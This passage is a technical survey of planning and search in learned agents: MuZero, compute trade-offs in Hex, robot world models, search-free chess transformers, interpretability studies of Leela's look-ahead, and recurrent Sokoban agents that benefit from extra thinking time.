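On the two-door grid, a trained agent would nearly always use the left door, so its recent games would contain few steps through the right one. Its model might wrongly predict a dead end there. This error would do no harm while the left door stayed open, but if that door closed, the search would depend on the model's predictions about the right door, for which it had the least training data.

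He and colleagues tested how well the model could support search by itself by removing the policy's guidance and replacing the value network with random play inside the model. This "free search" worked somewhat in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the real rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, search improved on the policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The policy therefore saves time, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search where the model is reliable. But it also discourages the unusual plans that a changed environment might require.

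These results seem hard to reconcile with MuZero's performance in Go, where searches far longer than those in training kept making it stronger. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, and added a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In the board games, the decoded positions stayed accurate for several imagined moves but were blurry by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts were often blurred or missing, and the predictions deteriorated noticeably beyond the five steps used in training.

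Averaging also protects the search in Go. The value estimates of imagined positions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average over a sequence of positions was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong the errors tended to go in one direction, so averaging did not reduce them, but they stayed within a limited range. Guei and colleagues also found that MuZero's value estimates in Gomoku remained accurate for about ten imagined moves after the game ended, which helps explain why it can search past the end of a game without much harm.

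More search simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### Paying in training or at the board

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training it takes to replace search in Hex, the connection game that Anthony and colleagues had used for expert iteration. He trained about 200 AlphaZero networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, all with search trees of 64 nodes, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He then had snapshots from the 9×9 board play with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

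Larger trees made the same network stronger, with the improvement tapering off at both ends of the range. Jones then worked out which combinations of training and search reached a given Elo rating. Ten times as much computation in training allowed about fifteen times less computation per move, down to a tree with a single node. In other words, for equal strength,

play compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18),

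because 10^1.18 is about 15. If each node costs the same, a player that needs 150 nodes could manage with about 10 after ten times as much training. Cutting the computation per move by a factor of 512 would take about 200 times as much training, if the same rate held throughout.

The rate compares multiples, not absolute amounts. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which fitted a new curve to some of Jones's data, estimates that a small Hex network uses about 4 million arithmetic operations per node. Searching 512 nodes to choose a move therefore takes about 2 billion operations. Jones's limit for a 9×9 training run was 10^17 operations, enough to choose nearly 50 million moves this way. Replacing search with training makes sense for a program that will play an enormous number of games or has to answer instantly.

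Jones was at first surprised that computation in training and at play could be exchanged so easily, since the same improvement seemed to need much less computation at play. His explanation is that a search only has to improve the decision in one position, while training has to improve decisions across all the positions the network may meet. This also limits what we can infer from the exchange rate about unfamiliar situations. Jones measured it on the same board and rules as in training, in a game small enough for his best networks to play perfectly with search, so it does not show how much extra training on familiar positions would help in a new kind of position.

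### When search helps at decision time

Choosing between candidate actions can help only if they lead to different results and the agent can predict which will be better. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, found a case where both conditions were largely unmet. They tested Cosmos Policy, a robot controller built from a video-generating model, on simulated kitchen tasks. The controller can propose several sequences of movements, predict the result of each and assign each a value.

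At 263 points in the tasks, the researchers saved the state of the simulation and tried eight candidates from it, twice each. In each attempt, the robot carried out the first 16 steps of a candidate and then went back to its usual policy. In 82% of the states, either all sixteen attempts succeeded or all sixteen failed. Picking the candidate with the highest predicted value gave a success rate 1.66 percentage points lower than picking at random. Even a selector that used the candidates' recorded outcomes gained only 1.40 points, and the uncertainty range for that gain included zero.

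Better value estimates could therefore have repaired the damage the selector did, but might not have improved results much further. The test changed only one short stretch of each attempt, though, so it does not rule out larger gains from choosing carefully throughout a task. Liu and colleagues also found a bug in the simulator that silently corrupted the robot's camera images. It affected 0.67% of episodes when the policy acted directly, but up to 65% in one search-heavy setup. They excluded the bug from their own comparison, but it could make search look worse than it is in other studies.

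A similar method did help in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper combined WEAVER, a learned world model for robot arms, with π0.5, an existing robot policy, on five real tasks such as stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans. The policy proposed four short sequences of movements, WEAVER predicted their results, and the robot carried out the one with the best predicted outcome. The average success rate rose by about 14%, with larger gains where the policy was weaker.

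This setup favored search. The tasks left the policy plenty of room for improvement, and the researchers had fine-tuned WEAVER on 50 attempts at each task by the same policy that proposed the candidates, so the model was predicting the kind of behavior it had trained on. The two robot studies also used different policies, tasks and ways of scoring candidates, so we can't tell from comparing them which difference mattered most. As with MuZero, the model was more useful for training than for choosing actions. When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the policy on practice data generated by WEAVER, success rose by 38%.

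Search also takes time, and in many settings the environment keeps changing in the meantime. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, studied versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that keep running while the agent searches. A small additional network sets the length of each search, from one to four frames, at 32 simulations per frame. Until the search finishes, the agent acts directly from its policy. They also studied Hex and Go, where the board does not change during a search but each player has limited total thinking time.

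The agent with flexible search times beat every agent with a fixed one. In Tetris it scored 45.6, against 27.6 for the best fixed time, and in Pac-Man and Snake it scored about 10% more. It searched longer in Tetris when the board was crowded and in Snake when the snake had little room. In Pac-Man it reacted quickly when a ghost was close and searched longest when the ghosts were far away. A close ghost may make the decision more important, but it also makes delay riskier.

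These experiments mostly compare different amounts of search, but in one, the flexible agent also played an opponent that did not search at all. It scored 0.95 out of 1 against that opponent in a version of Hex where running out of time loses the game. In all five games, the search had an exact simulator, which it also used to predict where the agent would be when the search finished. With a learned model like MuZero's, prediction errors would build up during the wait as well as during the search. Muppidi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

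## Chess networks that choose moves without search

In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, most agents performed only slightly worse when they stopped searching after training, but the Go agent performed much worse. Search also matters in chess, but the best chess networks play far better than most amateurs without it. Researchers have looked inside one of these networks for signs that it works out later moves before choosing its current one.

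### Fifteen billion evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how closely a network could approximate the results of a chess engine's search. They took 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess, extracted about 530 million different positions, and had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position. The resulting public dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion evaluations, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce.

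Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted a score of x centipawns into an estimated chance of winning:

win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 · x))

An advantage of one pawn (x = 100) gives a win percentage of 59%. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the bin for a given position and move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest expected win percentage. It never generates the position after the move or evaluates the opponent's replies.

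Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of three sizes, up to 270 million parameters, and entered them in a tournament with AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. They also tested every program on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program found the whole sequence of winning moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appear in the training data, so memorized positions cannot explain the scores.

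| Program | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | none | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | none | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | none | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | one move ahead | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
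| Leela, policy only | none | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | one move ahead | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 simulations, though it was 171 Elo points weaker in the tournament. It was also 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that labeled its training data. Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's. By the Elo formula, a player with a 566-point lead is expected to score about 96% against the weaker player.

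The "value only" programs try each legal move and evaluate the resulting position. Ruoss and colleagues count this as playing without search, but it uses the rules of chess to look one move ahead. Looking ahead this way raised Leela's rating by 126 points and AlphaZero's by 215.

Playing without search does not always save much time. The largest transformer took 57 milliseconds per position on average, because it has to evaluate every legal move separately. Leela took 116 milliseconds with 400 simulations and about 4 milliseconds with its policy network alone.

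### Two ratings for one network

The largest transformer also earned a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but its rating there was 2,299 when it played almost entirely against other bots. An Elo rating measures results against a particular group of opponents, and most humans on Lichess rarely play bots, so the two ratings may not be on the same scale. The tournament ratings in the table use the bot scale, because the researchers set the largest transformer's tournament rating to 2,299. Its 2,895 against humans therefore does not mean that it is stronger than Leela with search, which has a tournament rating of 2,858.

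The network's style may also work well against human opponents. Chess masters who reviewed its games described the style as aggressive, with frequent sacrifices that pose difficult problems. The network also made occasional tactical blunders, and in most of its losses to bots, a single blunder that the opponent punished could explain the result.

The network had trouble finishing games it was winning, and bots play on in lost positions where humans tend to resign. Its training labels gave every forced checkmate a win percentage of 100, whether it took three moves or five. Because the network had no record of its own earlier moves, it could start on one checkmate, switch to another on the next turn and never complete either. The labels contained nothing like the reward of −1 per move on the two-door grid, which makes a shorter route more valuable.

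The researchers used Stockfish to work around the problem. When the network rated its top five moves above 99%, the program checked this with Stockfish, which then chose among them. Some of the moves in already won positions therefore came from search.

Ruoss and colleagues also tested their smallest transformer at Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. The transformer's rating against bots was 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary blitz chess. They suggest that the positions were too different from those in training. The test did not include the same network with search, so we can't tell how much search would have helped.

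### Search in the training data

All these networks learned from the results of search. The labels in ChessBench came from Stockfish's search, and Leela's policy network, like AlphaZero's, learned to predict the visit counts of a tree search. The networks are amortized policies, and their strength is not evidence that a network can discover such play from reward alone, as a model-free agent would have to.

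The training data contain the results of the searches but not the sequences of moves that the searches examined. Stockfish supplied one number for each move, and Leela's searches supplied each move's share of the visits. If a network represents the later moves of a winning line, it must have learned to do so without that line as a training target.

Leela's networks have improved since the comparison in the previous table. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer whose attention adapts to the geometry of chess, so that, for example, squares a rook's move apart can easily exchange information. They trained a version with 191 million parameters on games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. The table below compares this version with the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, whose rating again sets the scale.

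| Network | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy only | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, value only | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

The Chessformer policy is somewhat stronger than the older network in play and needs less than a fiftieth of the computation. When it chooses moves by value, its rating is about the same as AlphaZero's with 400 simulations in the earlier tournament. Both versions are rated far below Leela with search (2,858). When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full Leela engine, the engine was more than 100 Elo points stronger than one using a convolutional network of similar size. Engines with Chessformer networks have beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments.

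In initial experiments by Monroe and colleagues, Chessformers trained on games from convolutional networks became almost as strong as those trained on games from other Chessformers. This suggests that the quality of the search used to generate the training games matters more than the network that guided it.

The Leela project's released networks include BT4, another Chessformer. In a test for *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), BT4 used one pass through the network per move and won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from BT4's imitation of search and fine-tunes the network to go beyond it.

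Ruoss and colleagues found some evidence that such networks may compute their moves in stages. They varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. Networks with 2 layers solved 55% of puzzles, those with 8 solved 80%, and those with 16 solved 81%, although those with 4 did worse than those with 2. More layers allow more steps of computation in sequence. Looking ahead would require such steps, but so would many other kinds of computation. Finding out what the layers compute requires examining their activations.

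### Swapping activations between two boards

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies T82, the Leela network in the first table. Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as convolutional, but Jenner and colleagues, who worked directly with its weights, describe it as a 15-layer transformer.

A transformer processes a list of items called tokens, and T82 has one token for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads copy information between squares, and a feed-forward part then processes each square separately. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which determine how much one square receives from the other. The network runs its layers once per move, so unlike the spreading network on the two-door grid, it cannot run extra rounds for a difficult position.

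In one of the study's puzzles, White starts by moving a knight to g6. Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4, which is the third move counting both players' turns. To choose the knight move for the right reason, the network would have to take the rook move into account before either piece moves.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with *activation patching*. They ran the network on the original board, then on a board with a small change, such as an added pawn, that made the knight move a mistake. They then ran it on the original board again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed board. If the knight move became much less probable, the replaced activations contained information that the network needed to choose it.

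The effect is the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of that move. A drop of 1.5, for example, lowers a probability of 50% to 18%.

The researchers generated a few hundred changes for a typical position and kept those that greatly reduced the probability Leela gave the correct move but hardly affected a much weaker network. Patching then points to computations that Leela performs and the weaker network does not. With a more obvious change, such as a pawn that attacks g6 and so makes the knight move bad, patching would mostly locate simple rules.

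### Three signs of look-ahead

Patching the square where the two boards differed had the greatest effect in the early layers, and patching the first move's landing square had the greatest effect in the last layers. Both results are unsurprising, because the boards differ in only one detail and the network computes a move's probability partly from the activations on its landing square. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

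The second sign is a path by which this information reaches the first move. Attention head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) often copies information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which in the example is from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues set the one attention weight that carries this information to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

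Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers identified 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When one of these pieces made the third move, they blocked that piece's heads from carrying information out of the landing square. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

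For the third sign, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square. It gives each candidate square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c,

where h_y is the list of activations on square y, h_1 is the list on the first move's landing square, and training sets the matrices U and V and the constant c. This is a bilinear probe, which compares two squares instead of taking a weighted sum of one set of activations. After layer 12, it picked the correct square in 92% of new puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so it was not simply working out the answer from the position.

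Together, these results are consistent with the network representing a short plan that affects which move it chooses. However, the researchers removed or disrupted the planned move and did not replace it with one they chose.

### The positions that count

The figure of 92% applies to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500, or 2.5%, using three main conditions:

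- The weaker network had to give each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%, so that the puzzle was hard to solve by simple rules.
- Leela had to give each of those moves at least 50%, so that it was already choosing the correct move.
- The weaker network had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious.

The last condition is included because the third move can be predictable only if the second one is. The filters make look-ahead easier to detect, but results from the filtered positions don't show how often Leela uses it in ordinary play or what happens when the opponent has several good replies.

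Sacrifices are also overrepresented. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, usually because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. Most effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, the special weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

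Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. They did not test whether Leela compares that line with others, as internal search would require.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz suggests that this move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

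Cruz also sorted the puzzles by where the moves land, giving each new landing square the next number. In a 111 puzzle, all three moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, the first two land on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares. L12H12 was important in 112 puzzles and much less so in the others. Two heads in layer 11 mattered more in 111 puzzles, and no single head stood out in 123 puzzles. The head that Jenner and colleagues found is therefore part of a mechanism for certain tactics and may not have the same function in other positions.

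The same patterns appear further ahead. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent's fourth move lands on the same square as the player's third and the fifth lands elsewhere. It had hardly any effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela processes the third, fifth and seventh moves in similar ways.

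The opponent's moves are harder to find in the network than the player's. Probes could recover some information about them, but patching their landing squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's moves landed there too. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation. A tree search cannot generally assume that replies are obvious, because a move's value depends on the opponent's best answer.

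Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Disrupting the squares in one line often made Leela choose the other, which suggests that it considers more than one possibility. This is closer to search than following a single line. But a network could also produce this result by scoring each first move separately, with some information about what follows, so the experiment does not establish how Leela compares the two lines.

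### Forgotten puzzles

Leela can look ahead and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined how T82's choice of move changes from layer to layer in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which feeds a network's intermediate activations into its output stage. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and recorded the resulting move probabilities.

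The resulting policies were playable and grew stronger with depth, though not steadily. With the layers numbered from 0 to 14, the Elo rating was 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 after layer 14. In one puzzle that required a knight sacrifice, the early layers favored captures. The sacrifice first became the top choice at layer 6. A queen check replaced it at layers 9 and 10, and a quiet rook move did so at layer 12, but the sacrifice was the final layer's top choice, with a probability of 88%.

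In other puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them and 23,601 that the network solved, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. In 46% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are checkmates in two.

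An intermediate layer could find the right move by luck, because there are many layers and the earlier ones tend to rate aggressive moves highly, which are often the solutions to puzzles. To test for look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and attention head L12H12 again carried information from it to the first move. The probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

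Their patching test detected look-ahead in 86% of the forgotten puzzles they could analyze. They then removed the single important weight in L12H12 in 2,068 of these puzzles where the correct move was still first at layer 13. The correct move lost first place in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when they removed all the head's other weights. Removing a similar weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44%. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the solutions. The figures are lower bounds because the information can take other paths, but simpler rules may still have produced some solutions.

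### Steering against safe play

In forgotten puzzles, the correct first move is usually a check or a capture, and 87% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice. In 68% of cases, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspect that a learned preference for safe play overrode the solution.

To measure such preferences, they used the handwritten evaluation terms of an old version of Stockfish, which give separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature c, they calculated how much it would change on average if the network's policy π chose the next move:

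Δc = Σ_m π(m) · [c(position after m) − c(current position)]

They applied this formula to each layer's policy. Later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less on attacking.

They then changed the preference directly. For each feature, they calculated the direction in activation space that most increased Δc in the final policy, using positions from ordinary computer chess games instead of puzzles. The most effective intervention pushed the layer 13 activations on every square against the direction for reducing the opponent's threats. The push was half the size of the average activation at that layer.

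The intervention raised the network's solution rate on 10,000 general puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. On a separate set of forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the intervention, it recovered 71.7%. Pushes in random directions were much less effective.

This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but it does not show that the preference caused every error that steering corrected. With steering, the network also solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover existing solutions. It makes the network more aggressive, which helps because puzzle solutions are often aggressive. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the features merely represented captures, checks and sacrifices, and found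 that this explained only part of the effect. They have not identified how the network implements the preference.

### What training asked for

The network learned to imitate a search, so its errors could be copied from that search. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's training search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the training target would have strongly favored the correct move.

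The last layer lowered the probability of the correct move in most forgotten puzzles, with the median falling from 26% to 16%. In solved puzzles, it raised the median from 47% to 80%. It also accounts for about 600 Elo points of the network's strength. A preference for safe moves is probably useful in most positions, since most moves that give away material are bad. Training can therefore favor this preference even though it is wrong in the minority of positions that call for a sacrifice.

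Finding look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its moves. Someone who had identified the mechanism might expect Leela to play a simple checkmate in two that it misses, and the miss alone might wrongly suggest that Leela cannot look ahead. Bush and colleagues' criterion requires plans to influence an agent's actions, and in forgotten puzzles look-ahead still raises the probability of the correct move, though not enough to make it the network's top choice.

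Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks too, though they ran the interventions only on T82.

### Recovering the move with search

External search can correct most of these errors. The table shows how often the full Leela engine played the correct first move in forgotten puzzles, depending on how many positions it could examine. In the last column, the engine used the move probabilities from layer 13 but kept the full network's value estimates.

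| Positions examined | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The first figure is zero by definition, because examining one position means playing the policy's top move. Search works here, as in the example with the pinned queen, because the network evaluates a later position more accurately than the present one. Its average estimate of the chance of winning is 22% in the starting positions of the forgotten puzzles and 76% after the correct first move. In 97% of these puzzles, the network gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. This also helps explain why Leela was stronger in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament when it chose moves by value than when it chose them by policy.

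The normal policy slows the search in these positions by directing it elsewhere first. Using layer 13 instead gives worse results in other positions. Without search, layer 13 gets only 77% of the solved puzzles right, but examining eight positions brings that back up to 98.6%.

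## A Sokoban agent that improves with time to think

Leela's network can spend longer on a harder position only with a search algorithm. Guez and colleagues trained a Sokoban network that can do so without one, using a design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It runs through the same layers several times before each move and keeps its activations for the next move, so making it wait gives it more time to compute.

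### Nine updates for every move

A DRC starts with an encoder, two convolutional layers that turn a picture of the board into a 10×10 grid with 32 numbers for each square. A convolution calculates each square's new numbers from those of the squares around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board.

The encoded board e then enters a stack of ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent unit with a memory c and an output h. A ConvLSTM has a separate memory and output for every square, and updates them in five steps:

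- f = σ(W_f ∗ x + b_f)
- u = σ(W_u ∗ x + b_u)
- o = σ(W_o ∗ x + b_o)
- c_new = f ⊙ c_old + u ⊙ tanh(W_c ∗ x + b_c)
- h = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)

Here x combines the encoded board, the output of the layer below and the layer's own previous output. The symbol ∗ stands for a 3×3 convolution, ⊙ multiplies corresponding entries, and σ maps each value to between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much of its old memory each square keeps, u sets how much new content enters, and o sets how much of the memory appears in the output. A square can therefore hold information for many steps or replace it immediately.

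One pass through the stack is a *tick*. A DRC(D, N) has D layers, each with its own weights, and runs the whole stack N times per move without changing those weights. For the most common version, DRC(3,3), the update at step t is

s_t = F(F(F(s_{t−1}, e_t), e_t), e_t)

where F is one tick and s contains all the memories and outputs. The innermost term, s_{t−1}, is what remains from the previous move. The top layer's output also goes into the bottom layer at the next tick, so each move involves nine layer updates in sequence.

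A 3×3 convolution carries information only one square at a time, which is slow if a box has to follow a winding corridor. At each tick, the DRC therefore also takes the mean and the maximum of every channel over the whole board, multiplies them by learned weights and passes the result to all squares. Every square then receives a signal that something is happening elsewhere, but not where. After the last tick, a small fully connected network computes the policy and the value estimate from the top layer's output and the encoded board.

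The design resembles the spreading network on the two-door grid, but a DRC has to learn its rule from reward. Guez and colleagues trained it on up to 900,000 levels for about a billion steps, with a memory laid out like the board but no world model, search procedure or solved levels to imitate.

### Solve rates in 2019

The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that each network solved after 20 million and 1 billion training steps. The levels come from the "unfiltered" set, the easiest of three that Guez and colleagues released as Boxoban.

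| Network | Design | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent, with a memory for each square | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | deep feedforward network with shortcuts between layers | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | ordinary feedforward convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | policy that receives imagined futures from a learned world model | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | recurrent, with a memory not arranged as a grid | 5% | 74% |
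| ATreeC | network with a small tree of imagined actions built in | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | network whose layers imitate value iteration | 12% | 56% |

Three of the networks that did worst had planning built into their structure, including I2A (Imagination-Augmented Agents) and a VIN (value iteration network). I2A ran its learned model 15 steps ahead. Its designers had originally reported that it solved 90% of levels, using freshly generated levels and a model trained in advance. The VIN repeatedly updates a map of values from neighboring squares, much as the spreading network does, which suits plain navigation. On 32×32 grids with obstacles, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, against 30% for the DRC, although the DRC was slightly ahead after ten million (99% to 97%). In Sokoban, the value of a square also depends on where the boxes are, so a map with one value per square is a poor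 fit.

The comparison somewhat favors the DRC, because Guez and colleagues tuned its training settings on Sokoban, though they also tried many settings for the VIN and ATreeC. And a high solve rate is weak evidence of planning, since a ResNet with no memory at all reached 96%. The two networks differ more on harder levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained both again for two billion steps, the DRC solved 76.6% of the "medium" Boxoban levels and the ResNet 59.4%. Their ResNet had 3.07 million parameters and their DRC only 1.29 million. (The 2019 paper lists quite different sizes, but its authors have since confirmed that some of those numbers were typographical errors.)

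The flat LSTM had as many layers and ticks as the DRC but failed on a quarter of the easy levels. Recurrence alone evidently does not explain the DRC's results, and the grid-shaped memory matters a great deal.

### Fewer levels, more layers

A network that memorizes solutions should do much worse on new levels than on its training levels, especially if there were few of them. Guez and colleagues tested this with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels. With 10,000, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 33.5 points lower for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. The larger network overfitted less, contrary to the usual expectation, and the same happened when the researchers trained both networks to imitate an expert instead of learning from reward. DRC(3,3)'s performance also dropped little when levels contained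 more boxes than in training.

Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels. Guez and colleagues think this is an exploration problem. An agent learns nothing about a level until it earns some reward there, and a large collection contains enough easy levels for the agent to learn skills that the harder ones require.

They also compared three ways of arranging nine updates. DRC(1,9), which repeats a single layer nine times, did worse than DRC(3,3). DRC(9,1), which has nine different layers and no repetition, learned more slowly at first but ended up performing about as well as DRC(3,3). After training on medium levels, it solved 94% of them, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Strong play therefore doesn't require repeated ticks, though DRC(9,1) is still recurrent because its memory carries over from move to move. It also solved 80% of the "hard" levels.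 A tree search guided by a small DRC solved more of them but took far longer.

### Six extra steps

Each thinking step at the start of a level gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks, or nine more layer updates, while the board stays unchanged. Guez and colleagues tested five trained networks with up to ten of these steps on the same 5,000 medium levels. The DRC's solve rate rose by about five percentage points. A flat LSTM did not improve, so recurrence alone is not enough to produce the benefit.

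The choice of levels probably made the effect easier to see. To build the medium set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times in a row with its memory erased at every step. A small amount of computation per move, with nothing carried over, is not enough to solve these levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 and measured a gain of 4.7 points with six extra steps. The introduction to their 2025 paper gives the same gain for showing the network the first observation ten times, but six is the correct number. In the 2024 paper's breakdown of results at six steps, the agent solved 6.87% of levels only with the extra time and 2.23% only without it. The difference of 4.64 points raises the solve rate from 76.6% to 81.3%. The ten may come from the 2019 experiment, where it was the upper limit.

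In the same breakdown, extra time also helped on levels the agent could already solve. On 19% of all levels, the agent solved the puzzle with or without the wait but earned a higher return after waiting, usually by taking a shorter route. On another 5%, it solved the puzzle either way but earned a lower return after waiting.

### Why waiting helps

Holding the agent still might help only because it prevents bad pushes while the network takes a few steps to settle, which would have little to do with planning. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this accounts for part of the gain. But even without the forced wait, the agent took more than six steps on average to get its first box onto a target, so many of the decisive pushes came after the wait would have ended.

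*Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines levels that the agent solved only when given six extra thinking steps. With the extra steps, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps later than it did without them. The second and third boxes also reached their targets later, but the last one arrived sooner. In one level, the agent without extra time pushed one box aside and then, while moving a second to its target, blocked the path of a third. Given time, it moved the second box first, which left room for the others.

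The blocked-corridor levels were built to detect this mistake. Training may even encourage it. Taufeeque and colleagues penalized their agent 0.1 for every step, ten times the penalty in the 2019 experiments, so an agent that solves fewer levels but solves them faster can earn more total reward.

Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer optimal solutions. But the number of thinking steps the network needed was barely related to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first. If the network searches, it apparently does so differently from A*. DRC(1,1) also benefits from waiting, but the extra time did not help it solve levels with longer solutions.

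Most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million of the two billion training steps. It then grew a little more and held steady on hard levels, but slowly shrank on medium levels even as the agent improved. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network gradually learned shortcuts for medium levels, including better judgment of when to hold back, and so depended less on extra time.

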